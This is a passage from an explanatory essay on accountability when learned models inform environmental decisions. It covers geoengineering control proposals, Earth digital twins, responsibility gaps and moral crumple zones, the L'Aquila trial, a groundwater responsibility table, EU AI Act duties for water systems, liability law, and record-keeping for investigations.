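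So far, people have stopped only small projects. In 2021 Harvard researchers suspended a balloon test in Sweden after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of northern Europe. After a US start-up released sulphur dioxide from balloons in Mexico, the Mexican government announced in 2023 that it would ban such experiments. Both cases depended on a government or community with influence over a particular place, and no country has that kind of control over the stratosphere.

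### Earth digital twins

Existing planetary systems are more modest. A digital twin of the Earth is a detailed simulation that scientists keep updating with observations, so users can examine current conditions and explore what might happen next. The European Union's Destination Earth programme put its first two digital twins into operation in 2024. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs both, mainly with physics-based models, and is adding machine-learning models.

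One twin forecasts extreme weather a few days ahead and can zoom in on a region in much finer detail. The other projects the climate decades ahead on a grid of 5 to 10 km, detailed enough to help people plan for river floods, city heat, wildfires and wind power. A water authority might use the second twin to see how a past drought would unfold in a warmer climate. The twin only supplies evidence, and the authority decides whether to build a reservoir.

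Chapman and colleagues distinguish projections of this kind from reinforcement learning, which needs a list of actions and a score. Someone still has to choose which scenarios a digital twin simulates, because the detailed simulations need some of Europe's largest supercomputers and scientists can run only a limited number. A city whose question wasn't included may have to plan with a scenario that someone else chose.

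### Proposals to manage the planet

Some researchers want to connect models like these to decisions. *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (2019), a wide survey of possible uses of AI, includes a section on "engineering a planetary control system". The section suggests that learned models could estimate how the climate responds to geoengineering, and that reinforcement learning could help decide where and when to release aerosols. The survey labels the idea long-term and its impact uncertain. *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications* proposes feedback control as a general method for systems that combine people and nature, with stratospheric aerosols as one application.

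Feedback is sound as engineering because nobody can predict exactly how much haze a given temperature will require. A system that measures the result and corrects itself should therefore do better than a fixed schedule. Supporters of research also argue that a government might one day use geoengineering in desperation, and that it would do less harm if scientists had already studied the side effects. In 2021, the US National Academies called for more research.

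Critics object that engineers are treating a political conflict as a control problem. In 2022 the political scientist Frank Biermann and colleagues called for an international agreement against using solar geoengineering. They argued that its risks are poorly understood, that the prospect of using it weakens efforts to cut emissions, and that existing institutions can't govern it fairly. The proposed agreement would bar deployment, outdoor experiments and public funding to develop the technology, but not climate research in general.

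Better controllers would not answer the objection about fair government, because in each of these simulations one controller pursues one set of targets, and no simulated country objects, cheats or drops out. Supporters can reasonably answer that refusing to study geoengineering won't stop a determined government from trying it. But their own simulations make a temperature target harder to defend as neutral. Lee and colleagues met the same targets with two different Atlantic climates, and Dubey and colleagues removed nearly all the warming over land but dried out the equator.

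## Who answers when a decision goes wrong

When a flood kills people in a street that nobody evacuated, the victims' families may want an explanation, compensation or a prosecution. Each may involve a different body, such as a weather service that has to explain its forecast, a county that has to pay, or a prosecutor who charges one person. Learned models complicate all three because the people who built the model, ran it and acted on it each knew and controlled only part of what happened.

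### When nobody meets the conditions for blame

People usually blame someone for harm only if that person could have foreseen and prevented it. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody meets both conditions, and he called this a responsibility gap. Suppose a river model trained mostly on large valleys fails to predict a flash flood in a small ravine. The developer knew about the weakness but had no say in how an agency used the model that night, and the duty officer could have sent a warning but had no reason to doubt the forecast.

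*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) defines the control condition strictly. A party is responsible for an outcome only if it could have prevented that outcome whatever everyone else did. In the paper's example, two factories stand on a river where 15 kg of a pollutant will kill the fish. If factory A dumps 20 kg and factory B dumps 10 kg, A is responsible, because the fish would have lived if A had held back. If both dump 20 kg at the same moment, neither is responsible, because neither could have saved the fish alone.

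A court would probably hold both factories liable in the second case, so this definition leaves gaps where the law would not. The paper's idea of second-order responsibility is more useful. Suppose B acts after A and can see what A did. If A doesn't dump its waste, the outcome depends on B alone, and B will be responsible if the fish die. If A does, nobody is responsible for the dead fish, but A is responsible for the gap. Similarly, a water agency that installs a model without naming anyone to check it may have been unable to prevent a particular bad forecast, but it could have made someone answerable for it.

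Some philosophers deny that AI creates a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that people's existing ways of holding each other responsible are flexible enough to cover harm from AI. Victims may also have a legal claim even when nobody deserves moral blame. RAND expects the organisation that deployed the system to be the main target of lawsuits, even for damage it could neither predict nor directly control.

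### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite problem in 2019. She called it a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human closest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

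In a well-known case from road transport, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber's weak safety planning and its failure to deal with the inattention that such monotonous work encourages. The company had earlier reduced the crew from two people to one.

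*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) proposes a rule for systems that refer uncertain cases to a person. If the system answers a case itself and gets it wrong, the AI and whoever designed the referral mechanism are responsible. If it refers a case that would have gone wrong anyway, the person who made the decision is responsible.

The rule rightly holds designers responsible for cases that never reach a reviewer. A fire agency could apply it to smoke that its software failed to flag. But for referred cases it creates a moral crumple zone, because it holds an analyst responsible for missing smoke even when the smoke is too faint for anyone to see in the image. The rule also assigns a share of responsibility to the AI, which can't pay compensation, so that share would have to pass to the developer or the agency.

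In the same paper, saving money reduces the blame for adopting a system. Suppose reviewers working alone would miss 3% of fires and the combined system misses 5%. The blame starts at the 2-percentage-point difference, and the savings then reduce it, but someone has to decide how much money makes up for a missed fire.

### Do oversight rules make flawed systems look safe?

Many governments respond to these problems by requiring a human to oversee the machine. In 2022 Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, examined 41 such policies and found that people generally can't do the oversight expected of them, partly because of automation bias. He also found that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can cite the human reviewer as its safeguard and the vendor can blame the same person when something fails.

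Green proposed reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and approve or reject it.

Other researchers accept much of the diagnosis but defend human oversight. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argued in 2023 that, besides correcting errors, people in such systems can keep a service running when the software fails, slow down a hasty process or give an affected person someone to talk to. A policy should therefore state which job the person has, and regulators should judge the whole system. Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues argued in 2024 that oversight can work if the overseer has enough power over the system, enough understanding of it, self-control and the right intentions.

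These replies support Green's demand for evidence more than they undermine it, because an agency would have to show that its reviewers meet such conditions. An agency could test the analysts who review wildfire cameras by mixing known fires into their queue. There may be no comparable test for a once-in-a-century flood, and an agency that had to wait for proof might keep using a worse forecast. Ali and Tintawi (2026), in *Governing Environmental Decisions with Artificial Intelligence*, find that oversight of environmental AI often remains procedural. A signature on a form can satisfy a procedural rule even if no one has examined the output.

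### L'Aquila: scientific advice and public reassurance

A case that did not involve AI shows how courts can separate an expert's work from an official's. In early 2009, months of small tremors had alarmed people in the Italian city of L'Aquila, and a local technician claimed he could predict earthquakes. On 31 March the civil protection department brought leading experts to the city for a meeting of about an hour. The head of the department, Guido Bertolaso, had told a regional politician in a phone call recorded by police that the meeting was a media operation to calm the public.

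At the meeting, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said a large earthquake was unlikely but nobody could rule it out. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, was far more reassuring in a television interview recorded beforehand. He said scientists considered the situation favourable because the tremors were releasing energy, and he agreed when the interviewer suggested having a glass of wine. Six days later, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 309 people.

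The claim about energy was wrong. The strongest tremor on the day before the meeting had a magnitude of 4.1. Each whole step in magnitude represents about 32 times more energy, so it would take around 2,000 tremors of that size to release as much as the earthquake did.

Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers with manslaughter, alleging that they had assessed the risk superficially and given people false reassurance. The prosecutors did not accuse them of failing to predict the earthquake. Some families in L'Aquila traditionally spent the night outdoors after a tremor, and relatives testified that victims had stayed in bed on the night of the earthquake because of what they had heard. In October 2012 a judge convicted all seven over 29 of the deaths and sentenced each to six years in prison.

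In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts. It held that they had to analyse the hazard by the scientific standards of the time and that informing the public was the civil protection department's job. It found that the false reassurance had come from De Bernardinis and upheld his conviction for some of the deaths, but reduced his sentence to a suspended two-year term. Italy's highest court confirmed both outcomes in November 2015. A court acquitted Bertolaso in a separate trial in 2016.

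Boschi's statement was advice, because it described what might happen and how uncertain it was. De Bernardinis's interview was in effect an instruction, because people who heard that the situation was favourable had a reason to stay indoors. Thomas van Stiphout and colleagues later found that the chance of a large earthquake had been too low to justify evacuating the city. But that doesn't justify the reassurance, because sleeping in the car for a night is a minor inconvenience and could be a sensible precaution for a family in a weak building even when the danger is small.

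The experts were acquitted, but they could have corrected the interview. An adviser who sees an institution misrepresent the science arguably has a moral duty to speak up, even if a court won't punish silence. A written statement of the risk in the experts' own words, released straight after the meeting, would have shown how the interview differed from their assessment. Instead, officials finalised the minutes only after the earthquake.

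### A responsibility table for groundwater

One way to prevent such confusion is to allocate the jobs in advance. *A Responsible Artificial Intelligence Framework for Groundwater Modeling* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a RACI table, a common project management tool that shows who is responsible (does the work), accountable (answers for the result), consulted and informed.

| Task | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
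|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensuring good data | Data providers | Data providers | Developers, water bureau, agriculture ministry, environmental sector | Public |
| Building the model | Developers | Developers | Water bureau, agriculture ministry | Data providers, environmental sector, public |
| Sharing out water and handling emergencies | Water bureau | Water bureau | Developers, agriculture ministry, environmental sector | Data providers, public |
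| Setting irrigation quotas | Agriculture ministry | Agriculture ministry | Water bureau, environmental sector | Data providers, developers, public |
| Assessing ecological effects | Water bureau, environmental sector | Water bureau | Developers, agriculture ministry, public | Data providers |
| Handling complaints and remedies | Public | Water bureau | Data providers, developers, agriculture ministry, environmental sector | – |

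The table's main strength is that each task has exactly one accountable party. One entry looks like a mistake, because it makes the public responsible for handling complaints and remedies. The researchers probably meant that residents would submit the complaints.

They give an example of a dangerous failure, in which a model underestimates how fast groundwater is falling in an irrigation area that already pumps too much. Suppose the model predicts a fall of half a metre over the next year, the agriculture ministry sets quotas on that basis, and the water table falls by two metres. Wells run dry and trees die. The data providers are accountable if their readings were wrong. The developers are accountable for the model's accuracy, the ministry for the quotas, and the water bureau for the ecological assessment and the complaints.

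Four parties are then accountable for one disaster. Suppose the area had few monitoring wells, which Chen and colleagues describe as a common problem in remote places. The data providers could say every reading was correct, the developers could say they did their best with sparse data, and the ministry could say it trusted the specialists. The table doesn't specify how large an error the developers may make before they are at fault, how to divide the blame or who pays the farmers.

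It also recreates the responsibility gap in one row. The ministry only has to inform the developers about irrigation quotas, possibly after setting them, even though the developers know the model's limits best. No row covers monitoring the model in use, withdrawing it, or deciding whether a forecast is good enough for setting quotas.

Chen and colleagues' experiment shows why someone needs to do that first job. They trained two neural networks on monthly records from the Heihe River Basin in north-west China from 1986 to 2008. To obtain more data, they drew a smooth curve through the 276 monthly values and took 841 points from it, about one every ten days. The networks predict one point ahead, which Chen and colleagues describe as the next day. An irrigation quota normally covers at least a season, so even a perfect forecast that short-range would be irrelevant to it. The curve also makes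 the test easier than real forecasting, because its shape between two measurements depends partly on the later one.

The framework recommends logging each stage, from data collection and model settings to predictions and scores, and storing the core records on a blockchain so that nobody can secretly alter them. A blockchain can't show whether an entry was correct when someone made it. The logs would help investigators find out what the model predicted. Investigators would also need to know who saw the forecast, what warnings came with it and why the ministry accepted it, but the framework doesn't include those items in its list of what to log.

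### EU duties for AI in water supply

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats an AI system as high-risk when it is a safety component in the water supply. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, such as a water utility, which uses it. A utility that builds its own system is both provider and deployer.

| | Provider | Deployer |
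|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, test the system, document it and show that it complies | Follow the instructions and check that any input data it controls are suitable |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it |
| Logs | Make the system record events automatically and keep any logs it controls | Keep any logs it controls |
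| Faults | Correct, disable or withdraw the system and report serious incidents | Suspend use and alert the provider and the authorities |

Both must normally keep logs for at least six months. The provider has 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 if someone has died and two if critical infrastructure is seriously and irreversibly disrupted. The overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, but the Act doesn't require evidence that they catch errors, as Green wants.

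These duties do not yet apply to water systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then, and new units of the same models, are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if those systems were exempt. A private water company could therefore keep using an old system indefinitely without meeting these duties, but a city water department with the same system could not.

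The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the high-risk rules too demanding and complains that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only bought time.

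It is also uncertain which systems the rules cover. *Critical Infrastructure*, from the EU's AI Act Service Desk, gives two examples of high-risk systems, AI that acts as a pressure sensor in a drinking-water network and AI that predicts sewage overflows that affect drinking water. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, adds that the operator's government must have formally designated it as critical. The same pressure sensor at a small utility without that status would fall outside the rules.

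The examples for electricity grids are hard to reconcile. AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about critical functions, such as shutdowns, counts as high-risk, but AI that detects anomalies for a human operator to check does not, because it only "enriches" the operator's decision. Most operators would struggle to tell these apart. The second example also gives companies a reason to add a nominal human check, which could exempt a system from the rules meant to make such checks effective.

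The July regulation clarified the definition of a safety component while the guidelines were in draft. The definition still covers any component whose failure would endanger people or property. The regulation adds that a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such risks. It also excludes AI that serves only efficiency or convenience, unless its failure would be dangerous. The final guidelines may therefore change some of these boundaries.

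Most of the decisions in earlier sections fall outside this category, including storm forecasts, fishing quotas and dam releases for flood control. A separate entry covers AI that sets priorities for dispatching emergency crews. The Act also exempts critical infrastructure from two duties that apply to many other high-risk systems: assessing the effects on fundamental rights and explaining decisions to the people they harm. A family that drank contaminated water therefore couldn't rely on the second duty to get an explanation.

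### Suing an agency or its supplier

Courts often protect public bodies from claims over difficult decisions, as Queensland's law protected the owner of Wivenhoe Dam. In the United States, people can't sue the federal government for negligence over policy decisions left to officials' discretion. In 1980 a storm killed fishermen off Massachusetts after the National Weather Service failed to repair a broken weather buoy. A trial judge found the government negligent, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 1986, ruling that the government had discretion over how to run a forecasting service.

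A 1928 law also protects the US government from most claims for flood damage. Landowners can sometimes get around both protections by arguing that the government has taken their property, since the Constitution then requires compensation even if nobody was careless. This argument can cover lost trees and houses, but not deaths. From 1993 to 2000, the Army Corps of Engineers repeatedly departed from a dam's operating plan to help farmers, and flooded a forest owned by the state of Arkansas. The Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that temporary flooding could count as a taking, and an appeals court later upheld an award of about $5.7 million.

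Private suppliers have less protection in Europe. A revised EU directive on product liability covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person won't have to prove that the company was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if the company refuses. But the directive does not treat information itself as a product, so a victim could more easily sue over faulty software that opened a dam gate than over an inaccurate flood map that an official misread.

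American suppliers can sometimes share the government's protection from liability. In a 1988 case about a military helicopter, the Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product matched them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. Courts disagree about how far this defense extends beyond military equipment. If it covered an AI flood model, victims might recover nothing from the agency or the company, even if both had known about the defect.

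### Models that agencies don't control

An agency that has to answer for a decision may rely on a model it cannot examine or keep. Its ability to do either depends mainly on whether the supplier runs the model or the agency has its own copy.

| | Supplier runs the model | Agency has a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | The agency sees outputs and whatever else the supplier shows it | The agency can test the model directly, but may not have the training data |
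| Freeze | Only if the contract allows it | The agency can keep the same version |
| Update | The supplier chooses when | The agency chooses when, but needs skilled staff |
| Withdraw | The supplier can end the service, subject to the contract | The agency can stop using it, but the supplier can't take it back |

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts released its AI weather model under a standard Creative Commons licence. Anyone may copy and adapt the model, and the Centre can't revoke that permission as long as they follow the terms. The licence also offers the model "as-is" and excludes liability as far as the law allows. A weather service can therefore keep using the version it has tested, but it bears nearly all the legal risk.

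When the supplier runs the model, the contract has to provide this control. Google often changes the hurricane model that the National Hurricane Center uses, so freezing a version for the hurricane season would let forecasters rely on its record. But a freeze would also keep a known fault in place until the season ended. A sensible compromise would be to run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks and let the agency decide when to switch, with a faster route for urgent repairs.

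In 2025, a group of public buyers supported by the European Commission published model clauses for AI contracts. For high-risk systems, the clauses require documentation, logs and human oversight, and give the public body a right to audit. They are voluntary, and a small river agency may have little chance of getting a large technology company to accept them.

The July regulation gives buyers some help. A provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its suppliers that covers the information and technical access it needs. If an agency turns someone else's general model into a high-risk system, the agency becomes the provider. The original company must then share its documentation and the ways it knows the model can fail, unless it has clearly stated that customers may not use its product this way. An agency that ignored such a statement would take on a provider's duties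 without the information it needed to fulfil them.

Agencies that use language models depend on even larger suppliers. The EU's voluntary code of practice requires the companies behind the most powerful general-purpose models to assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how. These arrangements identify who is responsible inside the company, but an agency would still need a contract to get answers from that person. RAND recommends that the organisation using the system also document one human owner for each system, rather than a committee. The owner would need the power to switch the system off, or they would become another moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they couldn't control.

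### What investigators need afterwards

After a failure, investigators have to reconstruct what each person knew at the time. They need the exact model version, the input data as they stood that day, the output and what appeared on the operator's screen. They also need the threshold in force, any override and the reason for it. If the agency keeps only the forecast, nobody can tell whether the model was wrong, a sensor failed or an official ignored a good warning.

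Six months is far too short for these records. The trial court ruled almost nine years after the 2011 Brisbane flood, and the investigation into the Valencia flood was still open after two years. An agency could keep ordinary logs for a few months and automatically preserve everything whenever someone dies, a warning fails or an operator overrides the system. It should also save a sample of uneventful days, because investigators can't judge whether an operator ignored an unusual signal without knowing how often similar signals meant nothing.

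Repairing a model can also destroy evidence. If a supplier corrects a flood model the morning after a disaster, the faulty version may no longer exist when investigators ask to test it. Under the AI Act, a provider must tell the authorities before altering a high-risk system in a way that could affect a later investigation. For models outside the Act, the contract should require the supplier to save a working copy before making any change.

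Aviation has long separated accident investigation from assigning blame. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, and US law bars lawyers from using the federal investigators' reports in claims for damages. This makes people more willing to admit mistakes, but bereaved families may feel that the process protects those responsible, so the courts still need access to the underlying evidence. In the Uber case, the criminal proceedings ended with the driver's guilty plea, while the safety investigation led to recommendations for the company and for state and federal regulators.
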